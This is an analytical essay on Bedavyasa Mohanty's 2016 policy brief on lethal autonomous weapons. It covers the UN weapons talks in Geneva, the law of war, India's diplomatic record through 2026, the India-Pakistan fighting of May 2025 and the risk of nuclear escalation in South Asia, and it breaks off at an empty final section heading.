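# Bedavyasa Mohanty on autonomous weapons, military AI and security in South Asia

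## Who Mohanty is and the debate he entered in 2016

Bedavyasa Mohanty is an Indian lawyer who worked on technology policy at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, from about 2016 to 2019. Most of his papers deal with encryption and police access to data, but one, *Command and Ctrl* (ORF, 2016), deals with lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. ORF published the paper, which is six pages plus notes, after governments had held three rounds of talks on LAWS under a UN treaty without agreeing on a definition. In it, Mohanty considers what rules states should make and what India should do in the meantime.

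### Career and publications

Mohanty finished his law degree at the National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata in 2015. According to the author note in his *‘Going Dark’ in India* (2016), he had interned at two research centres for internet and communications law, in Bangalore and Delhi, and at the Central Information Commission, a government body. He became a junior fellow in ORF's Cyber Initiative, which works on cyber security and internet governance. According to Lawfare's short biography, *Bedavyasa Mohanty*, he had also written on whether India's surveillance law is constitutional and on net neutrality as a competition law issue.

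The author note that the Observer Research Foundation (2016) printed with the weapons brief listed only cyber security and encryption as Mohanty's research fields. By December 2016 the list also included autonomous weapons and mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one country's police ask another country for evidence. The December note also mentioned his interest in how conflict will drive the regulation of future technologies. Autonomous weapons were still on the list in May 2019, in the note to his *The Encryption Debate in India* (2019). By then he was an associate fellow, about to leave for graduate study at the University of Michigan Law School.

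His main publications from those years are:

- *Command and Ctrl: India's Place in the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Regime* (ORF, 25 May 2016), on how states should regulate autonomous weapons and why India should acquire them.
- *‘Going Dark’ in India* (ORF, December 2016), on what a new Indian encryption policy should contain after the government withdrew its 2015 draft.
- *Hitting Refresh: Making India-US Data Sharing Work* (ORF, August 2017, with Madhulika Srikumar), on how Indian police collect data and obtain it from the United States.
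- *The Encryption Debate in India* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 30 May 2019), a history of Indian encryption rules and of the choices then before the government.

Only *Command and Ctrl* is about weapons. ORF returned to the subject in October 2017 with a panel called "Command and CTRL" at its cyber conference in Delhi. The Indian news site NewsClick covered the panel in *As Lethal Autonomous Weapons Loom Large, Experts Call for Human Intervention* (2017). The panellists were Arun Mohan Sukumar, who headed the Cyber Initiative, Neil Davison, from the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and John Mallery, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sukumar told the audience that international rules for these weapons would probably come only after a "scary" event involving one. His forecast is gloomier than anything in Mohanty's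 brief, where he treats international rules on use as something states can draft in advance.

### The Geneva talks

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty through which states ban or restrict weapons that they consider needlessly cruel or indiscriminate. The convention is a framework with its prohibitions in separate protocols, and the parties can add a protocol when they agree that a new kind of weapon needs one. Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024), in *India’s Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, count 127 parties and five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. A state that wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons could press for a sixth protocol.

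Nobody was negotiating a sixth protocol in April 2016. *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025) recounts that the parties had held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014. Delegates at such meetings exchange views without drafting anything binding. Outside pressure was growing, though. In 2015 more than 1,000 researchers in AI and robotics, along with public figures such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, signed an open letter that warned of an arms race and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the proposed requirement that people keep enough control over a weapon to answer for its use, though how much is enough was disputed then and still is.

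The last informal meeting ran from 11 to 15 April 2016, about six weeks before Mohanty's brief appeared. Delegates were still discussing basic questions, as the Indian statement Mohanty summarises shows. D.B. Venkatesh Verma, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for arms negotiations in Geneva, asked other states not to let the technology gap between countries widen. He warned them against encouraging the use of these weapons on the presumption that they would reduce casualties. He also conceded that terms like "meaningful human control" were hard to define, and wanted much more deliberation before anyone drew conclusions. Mohanty thought this position sound in the short term but doubted that India could sustain it, since talks in Geneva were unlikely to slow the weapons' development.

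Later in 2016 the treaty's review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts to examine the technology. UN Geneva announced the group's first session for 13 to 17 November 2017 in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017). An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the session, and by Teicher's count 86 countries attended. Mohanty was writing after the informal meetings but before the formal group existed, when an Indian author could reasonably hope that his country would shape what came next. R. Shashank Reddy also wanted India to take a leading part in the global discussion. His longer paper, *India and the Challenge of Autonomous Weapons* (2016), was published for the think tank Carnegie India on 22 June 2016.

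### The law of war and export controls

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armies may fight a war, whoever started it. It bans some weapons outright because of the kind of harm they do; Mohanty's examples are chemical and biological weapons. Most other weapons are lawful, but IHL restricts how people use them. A soldier who deliberately fires a rifle into a crowded market, for example, commits a war crime. Fighters must distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Many of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, and Mohanty applies its articles to autonomous weapons.

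Such weapons fit the scheme awkwardly because the duties fall on people. NewsClick reported that Davison insisted at the Delhi panel that nobody can transfer a legal obligation to a machine. He was concerned about the interval between switching a weapon on and what it ends up doing, because a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will hit cannot judge beforehand whether the target is lawful. Mallery called the distinction between human and machine a red herring. He said that people really want correct operation, which becomes hard to guarantee once a system leaves the conditions its designers assumed. The two views are compatible up to a point, since a commander also can't foresee how a weapon will behave outside those conditions. But a better machine could in principle satisfy Mallery, while Davison would still require a person to answer for the attack.

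Export controls are trade rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war. They require companies to obtain a government licence before selling certain goods abroad, including arms and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their controls on these goods. India was not a member in 2016, and Mohanty counted the arrangement among the obstacles to Indian research on advanced weapons.

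His later work on encryption gives an example of these controls. In the 1990s, Mohanty writes, the United States let companies sell encryption products overseas only if the key was shorter than 40 bits, which in effect kept them weak enough for the US National Security Agency to break. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1997 Gulshan Rai, who later became India's national cybersecurity coordinator, complained that foreign licence restrictions kept products with keys of 56 bits or more out of India. Encryption is a dual-use technology because banks and online shops need it as well as armies. Mohanty saw a similar overlap in autonomous weapons, because they rely on machine learning that companies also develop for civilian products.

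### Two definitions and a ship's gun

Mohanty quotes two definitions of an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense defines it as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they can do this without further input. The Red Cross defines it more broadly as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". It lists those functions as selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying or tracking it) and attacking it (neutralising, damaging or destroying it).

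Mohanty calls the Red Cross's definition the more expansive of the two, and its wording is broader. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what the operator still has to do after activating it, while the Red Cross defines it by whether a machine performs the relevant tasks.

The Phalanx gun is a good test of the Red Cross's definition. The US Navy has carried it on warships since 1978 to shoot down incoming anti-ship missiles. Mohanty quotes the navy's description of the gun as performing its "own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". These closely match the functions on the Red Cross's list, which include searching, detecting, tracking and attacking. The Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon under that definition, whatever its crew is doing.

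The crew matters more under the Pentagon's definition. Sailors activate the Phalanx, which then finds and fires at missiles without waiting for them. The department's addition about supervised weapons means the gun still qualifies if an officer is watching and can stop it, although the definition's first sentence alone might suggest otherwise. The Phalanx therefore arguably fits both definitions, and they differ less than Mohanty suggests, at least for this gun.

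The wording could matter more for a missile that a person aims and that then follows its target unaided. The Red Cross lists tracking as a critical function, while the Pentagon's sentence mentions only selecting and engaging. It is still arguable whether the Red Cross would count this missile as autonomous, because it also describes a weapon that selects *and* attacks without human intervention, and here a person selected the target.

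Other governments define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. British officials maintain that no existing weapon is autonomous by their parameters, according to Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*. By that standard, the Phalanx is not autonomous. A treaty banning autonomous weapons as the British define them would therefore not require any navy to give up a weapon it now has, while a ban that used the Red Cross's definition without exceptions would outlaw a missile defence that has been at sea since the 1970s.

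Mohanty proposed that lethality, rather than autonomy, should determine which weapons need the world's attention. The Phalanx fires at missiles, and the German army's Mantis, a set of six 35 mm guns, fires at projectiles that come close to a base. He thought that defensive systems like these, aimed at objects, perhaps did not need that attention, and that policymakers should concentrate on machines able to make decisions about killing. Davison said in Delhi that people who want to understand autonomous weapons should study missile and rocket defences, because these already do some of their own targeting. Davison's approach seems more useful. Even if such guns need no new rules, navies have decades of experience in supervising them, which would help anyone trying to work out what human control means in practice.

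States have still not settled the matter. In *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, Pradhan (2025) describes the international debate as still deeply divided, especially over whether IHL can permit autonomous weapons at all. In *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (November 2025), another Indian think tank, the Takshashila Institution, proposed a new definition of these weapons centred on the ability to perform a range of functions autonomously. This is closer to the Red Cross's emphasis on functions than to the Pentagon's emphasis on activation.

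Mohanty thought India should not wait for an agreed definition. In *Command and Ctrl*, he argues that policymakers cannot hold back the development of autonomous weapons but can regulate their use. He therefore thinks India should help write the rules while building such weapons at home and importing the technology it lacks, before Pakistan can obtain such weapons from China and offset India's advantage in conventional forces.

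## Regulating the use of autonomous weapons, not their development

In his brief for the Observer Research Foundation, Mohanty gives three reasons for regulating the use of autonomous weapons but not their development. The machine learning inside these weapons also goes into civilian products, so limits on it would deprive the public of some benefits. Engineers improve it in small steps, and it is hard to tell which steps have a military use. New international rules take years of consultation, while computing power, according to a forecast he cites, would keep doubling every two years until the mid-2030s. He adds that a ban "may be ill advised" because automation brings tactical and strategic advantages.

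### Can states regulate development?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already forbid states to develop, make or stockpile biological and chemical weapons, which rely on dual-use technology. Both treaties judge dual-use materials by their purpose, so a company may produce chlorine to treat drinking water but not to fill shells. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would allow research on image recognition but stop an arms maker from combining that technology with a warhead in a system that picks its own targets. Dual use is a good reason not to ban machine learning, but the researchers who signed the 2015 open letter had not asked for such a ban.

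Checking compliance is a bigger problem. The chemical convention has an inspectorate, which can visit plants and take samples. The biological convention has none, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Autonomous weapons would probably be even harder to inspect. A drone that waits for a pilot's command and one that doesn't may have the same airframe, camera and chips, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update after the inspectors had left. Mohanty's point about small steps is strong here, but it also weakens rules on use, because investigators who reach the site of a strike would need the attacker's logs to learn whether a person chose the target. He does not discuss how to verify either kind of rule.

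Other writers on South Asia have disagreed about whether to regulate autonomous weapons early. In a 2020 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Yanitra Kumaraguru defended a pre-emptive ban, while Petr Topychkanov pointed out that nuclear arms control had never restricted a technology at the research stage. He seems to be right about research, but treaties have restricted the next stage. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space. American negotiators understood development to begin when a system left the laboratory for field tests. Mohanty uses "development" for everything from basic research to a finished weapon, but his case against controlling research is much stronger than his case against controlling weapons trials.

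Later events partly support Mohanty's argument about speed. The Geneva talks were already two years old when he wrote, and in November 2026 the parties to the CCW gave themselves two more years. However, slow diplomacy delays rules on use as much as rules on development, since both have to pass through the same conference. The argument favours rules on use only if they stay valid for longer. That is plausible, because the duty to spare civilians has outlasted many generations of weapons, but he never quite argues it.

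The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer but not their development, which is close to the approach Mohanty recommends. However, states agreed to it before any army had used such a laser in war, so it is a counterexample to his argument that policy comes too late.

China later adopted a version of Mohanty's distinction between using autonomous weapons and developing them. Pradhan lists China among about 30 states that want to prohibit the development, production and use of autonomous weapons, but Chinese diplomats said in 2018 that they wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous ones. A government with this position can support a ban and still build the weapons, so its neighbours have to trust it not to use them.

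Mohanty himself comes close to this objection when he writes that once a country has developed these technologies, it will be hard to restrict them to certain branches of its military or certain battlefields. He concludes that states need better rules for the conduct of war, but one could equally conclude that they should intervene before the weapons exist. He also complains that export controls hold back Indian research, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that policy cannot constrain development.

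### Lethality as the test

Mohanty's lethality test focuses on systems "capable of, and designed to evaluate, 'lethality'", which he calls an ends-based approach. The test would probably leave out guns like the Phalanx.

It isn't clear what Mohanty means by lethality. If he means the ability to kill, the test covers every rifle and doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from others, since a missile is equally deadly whether a pilot or a computer selected the target. If he means that the machine judges whom to kill, the test is still about autonomy, but only in decisions about people. The second reading makes more sense. The Red Cross has taken a similar position since 2021, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, with limits on the rest.

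A weapon meant for objects can still kill people. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery, a defence against aircraft and missiles, classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers in charge fired, killing both airmen. A test of lethality could also miss systems that matter a great deal in war. One of Mohanty's own examples is an unmanned vessel that the Pentagon's research agency was testing in 2016. It could spend 60 to 90 days at sea and would track enemy submarines. The vessel would pass the test because it is unarmed, even though finding a submarine is a large part of the effort to sink it.

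According to Pradhan, Indian officials similarly hold that IHL applies to a weapon's effects and not to the technology inside it. She compares this with the CCW's treatment of lasers, where states banned only the ones that blind people. The comparison is limited because a doctor can confirm blindness, whereas the main complaint about autonomous weapons is that nobody decided to kill, and the victim's wounds would look the same if someone had.

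### The articles of Additional Protocol I

Mohanty then applies six articles of Additional Protocol I. Several of his readings need correcting against the treaty's text.

- Article 35 bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, as well as those likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Mohanty thinks autonomous weapons may pass if programmers set their parameters carefully. He is probably right that they pass, but the parameters have little to do with it, because a bullet does the same damage to a soldier's body whoever or whatever aimed it. He also finds a ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons in this article, when that ban is in Article 51(4).
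- Article 36 obliges a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Mohanty describes this as a duty to ask whether the development itself is prohibited. The real wording is awkward for his thesis in another way, since it places a legal check on weapons while engineers are still working on them.
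- Article 48 is the source of the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Mohanty quotes it accurately and doubts that autonomous weapons on the front line could always make the distinction.
- Article 51(4)(a) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. Mohanty's concern is a machine that responds automatically to whatever it perceives as a threat. A mistaken hit does not in itself break this rule. The difficult case is the one Davison raised in Delhi: a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will hit may not have directed it at anything specific.
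- Article 57(2)(b) is the source of the duty to call off a mistaken attack. Mohanty objects that people will find it hard to intervene once an autonomous weapon has fired. This is his best legal point, although it is also true of an ordinary artillery shell.
- Article 58(a) tells each party to try to remove civilians "under their control" from the vicinity of military objectives. Mohanty thinks this obliges the attacker to clear the area first. It mainly binds the defender, who usually controls the place under attack. The attacker's nearest equivalent is the duty in Article 57(2)(c) to give effective advance warning where circumstances permit.

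Mohanty hardly mentions proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. The rule appears in Article 51(5)(b) and in the second half of Article 57(2)(b), which he cites. This is a serious gap, because proportionality may be the hardest rule for a machine to follow. A camera and a good classifier might one day tell a tank from a bus more reliably than a tired soldier can. But to decide whether destroying the tank justifies killing three people in the house beside it, someone has to know how much the tank matters to the battle and make a moral judgement.

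Mohanty also thinks that what the law requires depends on the battlefield, and cites a 2014 article by the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman. This is sensible, since a weapon that would be reckless in a city may be lawful in the open ocean. He also writes that in naval and aerial warfare, where civilians are few, the use of autonomous weapons "can be unrestrained". But Article 57(4) requires all reasonable precautions to protect civilians at sea and in the air too, and civilians are sometimes present there. In 1988, the crew of an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people.

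India has ratified the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 but has not joined Additional Protocol I, which Mohanty does not mention. The Red Cross's list of parties to the protocol also omits Pakistan and the United States, but includes China. India must still follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, which the Red Cross counts as customary law binding every state. Whether custom also requires the weapons reviews in the protocol's Article 36 is less settled. India's commitment on reviews comes partly from eleven guiding principles that the CCW parties adopted in 2019. According to Seminar's summary, these include a duty to determine whether emerging weapons comply with international law.

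Existing law does not cover every difficulty, so Mohanty recommends special rules for autonomous weapons and a "comprehensive and future-proof" definition of meaningful human control, developed jointly by many states. Indian researchers are still working on this. In *Towards a Framework for Human Control*, Madhavan (2025) traces the controversy to the transfer of critical decisions from people to machines.

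Governments made some progress in September 2026, when the CCW's expert group agreed on a text about "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records delegates' reactions. The American delegate praised the paragraphs that explain the two concepts, while Panama's regretted that the text gave no guidance on how to apply them. Italy's noted that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", a phrase loose enough to fit very different weapons. States therefore have part of the definition Mohanty wanted, but still lack the practical guidance a commander would need most. That November, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) was still urging them to act to preserve meaningful human control.

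### The quickest step in an attack

Mohanty ends the brief with a reason to think that armies may not let machines fire on their own soon. Military planners divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that engagement takes the least time, so removing the human from that step would save almost no time. Mohanty reports this as the view of "at least one school of thought". If this is true, he writes, the legal problems shrink considerably, but India should still automate the other steps.

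Dahm may well be right about the time, but armies have since found another reason to automate engagement. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video and needs a radio link until impact. Jammers near the target often cut that link, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. Developers in Ukraine responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has marked on the screen and guides the drone through the rest of its dive. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Gains that large give an army a strong incentive to automate engagement even if it saves no time.

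Most of these drones probably don't count as fully autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, because a person still selects the target, so their use doesn't show whether armies will use fully autonomous ones. Nobody can call off the attack for a few seconds, but the pilot has just seen what the drone is about to hit. A drone that lost contact and then searched for its own target would be different, and software that recognises and follows a vehicle is a step towards it. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, already describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. He uses the term broadly, and many of the weapons he counts may still have a pilot.

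Mohanty's legal inference is weaker than the argument about time. Suppose software tracks people's movements across a city and gives an officer a list of suspected fighters, and the officer approves each strike. A human still decides whether to strike, but the software has already classified each person as a combatant or a civilian, which is the judgement Article 48 calls for, and the officer may have no independent way to check it. Automating surveillance and targeting would therefore leave much of the legal difficulty in place, even if no machine fired without permission.

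### India's position in Geneva, 2015 to 2026

Mohanty describes India's diplomacy as a hedge. He writes that, until autonomous weapons arrive, India is trying to preserve the balance of conventional power it enjoys in the subcontinent. His main evidence is a statement in which Ambassador Verma warned against a wider technology gap, but he seems to have misdated it. His endnote gives 17 April 2016, two days after that year's meeting ended. The file name in the link begins with "2015", and the previous year's meeting ended on 17 April 2015, so Verma almost certainly made the statement then. The mistake matters little to Mohanty's interpretation, since India's position changed slowly, but the statement isn't evidence of what India thought in April 2016.

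India soon took a larger part in writing the norms, as Mohanty had wanted. Gill, who had chaired the expert group's first session, chaired it again in 2018, and Bhatt and Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, credit India with an instrumental role in leading the group towards the eleven guiding principles. The group agreed on ten of them under Gill and added the last in 2019 under his successor. The principles, which are not binding, affirm that IHL applies to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for them, and that peaceful uses of the technology should not be hampered.

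India has been much less receptive to binding rules and prefers voluntary commitments. Pradhan places it among the states that want some regulation and human control, but notes that it leans towards those, led by Russia, that consider existing law sufficient. At a UN session that NDTV covered, an Indian representative asked for discussions grounded in "operational realities" and offered India's own framework for trustworthy AI in defence as a model. Pradhan links this caution to Pakistan's nuclear arsenal and China's military modernisation, which give India reason to keep its technological options open.

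India's votes at the UN General Assembly changed more than its arguments did. In 2023 India was one of four states to vote against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia. A year later India (2024) abstained in committee on the next one, saying that the expert group in Geneva was already dealing with the full range of concerns. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records the final vote as 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 India (2025) voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns. It abstained on one paragraph about human rights law, which it considered outside the committee's remit, and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. India seems to have responded to friendlier drafting without changing its mind about a treaty.

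India (2024) explained its preference for the CCW at the treaty's annual meeting that year. It praised the "fine balance" the convention strikes between humanitarian concerns and military necessity, and said a common understanding of what these weapons are is critical to any regulation. Mohanty had complained in 2016 that the search for an inclusive definition was counterproductive. His government took the opposite view, and after three more years of talks the expert group agreed on a characterisation.

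The group included that characterisation in the report it adopted on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings since 2024. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", including measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. States have begun to look beyond the moment of use, though only in a non-binding text. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted to move on to negotiations. India endorsed the report but asked for more time to deliberate and a forum where states could compare how they apply the principles domestically. It also warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research, which is close to Mohanty's position on development.

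The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support but was weakened over two days of closed talks. The conference decides by consensus, so any party can block a text. By two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft no longer committed states to a treaty, only to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words as well, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold favours a treaty and regards the result as a failure. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports a more hopeful view from the conference president, Julien Thoni, who expected the next two years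 to clarify which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states could regulate.

The outcome suits India fairly well because the talks stay in the CCW, the legal force of the instrument is undecided, and India keeps a veto over the result. Mohanty thought India's cautious diplomacy might prove unsustainable, but it has lasted for a decade, perhaps partly because other states did the blocking. In Løvold's account of the final week, Russia and the United States weaken the text, and India does not appear.

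## India's military advantage and the risk of nuclear escalation

Mohanty's case for acquiring autonomous weapons rests mainly on India's rivalry with Pakistan. In his brief for the Observer Research Foundation, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. India has stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces than its rivals in the subcontinent.
2. Pakistan would want autonomous weapons in order to close the gap.
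3. Pakistan could probably get them from China, which has a significant head start.
4. International talks are unlikely to slow the weapons' development.
5. India should therefore develop such weapons at home, import what it cannot yet make, and press for international rules that let states trade the technology.

Mohanty also expected autonomous weapons to make the strongest armies even stronger. He notes that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend $18 billion on new military technology in response to Russia and China. His premise about the talks has held up so far, since the parties to the CCW are still discussing what kind of instrument to write. His other premises have a more mixed record.

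### A lead over Pakistan but not over China

India has a large advantage over Pakistan in military spending. SIPRI estimates that in 2024 India spent about $86 billion on its armed forces and Pakistan about $10 billion. But India has to keep many of its troops on the border with China, which spent about $314 billion that year.

Mohanty's argument about preserving an advantage therefore covers only one of India's two nuclear-armed rivals. Topychkanov (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, writes that Indian writers often make a similar complaint about studies of nuclear weapons in "South Asia", because the term leaves out China, the threat that worries them most. China may be the better reason for India to want autonomous weapons, since a weaker army has more to gain from cheap machines that can replace expensive ones. Mohanty treats China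 mainly as Pakistan's supplier and does not make this argument.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India bombed targets in Pakistan, and the two countries fought until 10 May with jets, missiles, artillery and, for the first time on this scale, drones.

The fighting supports Mohanty's premise about Chinese supplies, although the evidence mostly concerns piloted aircraft. Pakistan said its air force shot down several Indian jets on the first night. American officials told Reuters that a Chinese-made J-10 had brought down at least two, and India's chief of defence staff later acknowledged losses without giving a number. According to SIPRI, China supplied 81% of Pakistan's arms imports between 2020 and 2024.

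Many of the drones seem to have come from somewhere else. Indian officers said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the night of 8 May, and that the first wreckage they examined appeared to come from a Turkish model, the Songar. Mohanty did not consider Turkey. Drones are much easier to make than fighter jets, so Pakistan can choose between several suppliers, and India can't count on diplomacy with any one of them to keep the technology out of Pakistan.

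India used loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead, circle over an area until they find a target, and then dive into it. Pakistan said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harops. A Harop can home in on a radar's signal by itself, or an operator can steer it by camera. Neither government has explained which method India used. An older Israeli model, the Harpy, finds and attacks radars without a human approving the attack, so it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, lists India and China among its buyers in *Army of None* (2018), so India may well have owned a weapon of the kind Mohanty recommended before he recommended it.

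It is hard to tell how much the drones mattered. India said it had stopped most of Pakistan's, and that Pakistan had probably sent them to test Indian air defences and gather intelligence. A drone can do both even if the defenders shoot it down, because they have to switch on their radars first. Most of the drones on both sides probably flew under remote control or along set routes, so four days of fighting provide little evidence of how fully autonomous weapons would affect the military balance. The fighting does suggest that Pakistan can offset some of India's advantage with imports, as Mohanty feared, even without autonomy.

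### Making weapons at home

Mohanty hoped that "Make in India", Prime Minister Narendra Modi's manufacturing campaign, would bring technology companies such as Infosys and Tata Technologies together with the state's Defence Research and Development Organisation. Two Indian contributors to Topychkanov's volume broadly shared the hope. Kritika Roy, of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in Delhi, thought companies could easily pass their knowledge of AI to the armed forces, at least at a basic level, but expected cautious procurement rules to delay the use of AI in important systems for many years. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired rear admiral, reported that a defence ministry task force had recommended in 2018 that the government work with start-ups.

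In 2025 the Indian government gave much of the credit for stopping Pakistan's drones to Akashteer, a network that combines data from many radars and helps officers assign guns and missiles to targets. Bharat Electronics, a state-owned company, makes it. Akashteer fits the advice at the end of Mohanty's brief better than the advice at the beginning, because it automates the steps before an attack. He wanted India to automate those steps even if people kept the decision to fire.

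Home production has not made India independent of China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the government planned to spend about $234 million over three years to encourage Indian drone makers, who still relied on China for some motors, sensors and cameras. Earlier that year the defence ministry cancelled orders for 400 army drones because they contained Chinese parts. Mohanty worried about Chinese sales to Pakistan, but India also faces the risk that China could cut off its supply of parts.

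### The missing nuclear step

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and any large war between them could become nuclear. Mohanty mentions nuclear weapons only in his introduction, as an earlier technology that changed international politics. He does not ask how a change in the balance of conventional forces would affect the risk of nuclear war. The arguments from here on come from other writers or are inferences from their work.

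In a 2025 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer write that a nuclear-armed state that thinks its conventional forces are inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a war. If India followed Mohanty's advice and its lead over Pakistan grew, Pakistani generals would have less hope of stopping an Indian invasion by conventional means and more reason to threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Mohanty wanted to prevent Pakistan from getting autonomous weapons and closing the gap, but that outcome might reduce one kind of nuclear risk, because Pakistan would have less need to make that threat.

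A good objection to this is that stronger conventional forces might make Pakistan feel freer to start a limited conflict, which can grow. Roy describes the region as having a "stability–instability paradox", in which nuclear weapons prevent all-out war but leave room for limited conflicts. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

The kind of weapon probably matters more than which country is ahead. Drones that can stop a column of tanks would help Pakistan defend itself without nuclear weapons, while drones that can find its missile launchers would threaten its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, make a similar distinction about nuclear forces themselves. They say AI could weaken strategic stability if it helped a dominant power undermine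 a weaker one's deterrent, but strengthen it if it helped the weaker power catch up. Researchers usually use "strategic stability" to mean a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or to expect a first strike.

That report concluded a SIPRI project on AI and nuclear risk, and Topychkanov's volume was the project's study of South Asia. Mohanty is not one of that volume's eight authors, and he did not co-author the final report or either of the project's two 2019 volumes. Boulanin (2019) and Saalman (2019) edited those two, which have the same title as Topychkanov's.

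### Finding hidden weapons

Pakistan protects its nuclear weapons by hiding and moving them. Saima Aman Sial, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, explains in Topychkanov's volume that this is already difficult so close to India, because nearby forces are easier to find and hit. AI could make it harder. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels, describes how software can search satellite images for mobile launchers and guide conventional missiles accurately enough to destroy hardened ones, which used to require a nuclear warhead. A government that expects to lose its weapons this way may decide to use them first.

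Sial thinks Pakistan would respond with better defences or more mobile launchers. Pakistan also plans to put nuclear weapons at sea, where they would be harder to destroy. In peacetime it keeps warheads apart from the missiles that carry them, which guards against accidents and unauthorised launches. A submarine has to carry both, so putting the weapons at sea would remove that safeguard.

Sial sees India moving towards a doctrine of striking first at Pakistan's nuclear forces. She cites India's cruise missiles, missile defences and 2019 anti-satellite weapon test. India's declared policy is still not to use nuclear weapons first, and much of what she lists could also serve other purposes, including deterring China. But Pakistan's fear can do harm even if it's mistaken. Contributors to Boulanin's volume point out that AI is mostly software, which outsiders can't count as they can count missile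 silos in satellite images. A state could therefore take dangerous precautions against a capability its rival doesn't have.

Kulshrestha worries about conventional weapons powerful enough to replace nuclear ones. He argues that swarms of small drones carrying new "nanoenergetic" explosives could do as much damage as a primitive atomic bomb without the radiation. A state could then make a devastating attack without breaking the taboo on nuclear first use. The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. If the new explosives were twice as powerful as TNT, matching it would take 1.5 million drones carrying 5 kg each. Kulshrestha also cites a much more optimistic forecast, that the explosives could match TNT at a hundredth of the weight, which would reduce the number to 30,000. Fewer would be enough in practice, because many small explosions spread damage more efficiently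 than a single large one, but his comparison still depends heavily on a forecast that may not come true.

### Minutes to decide

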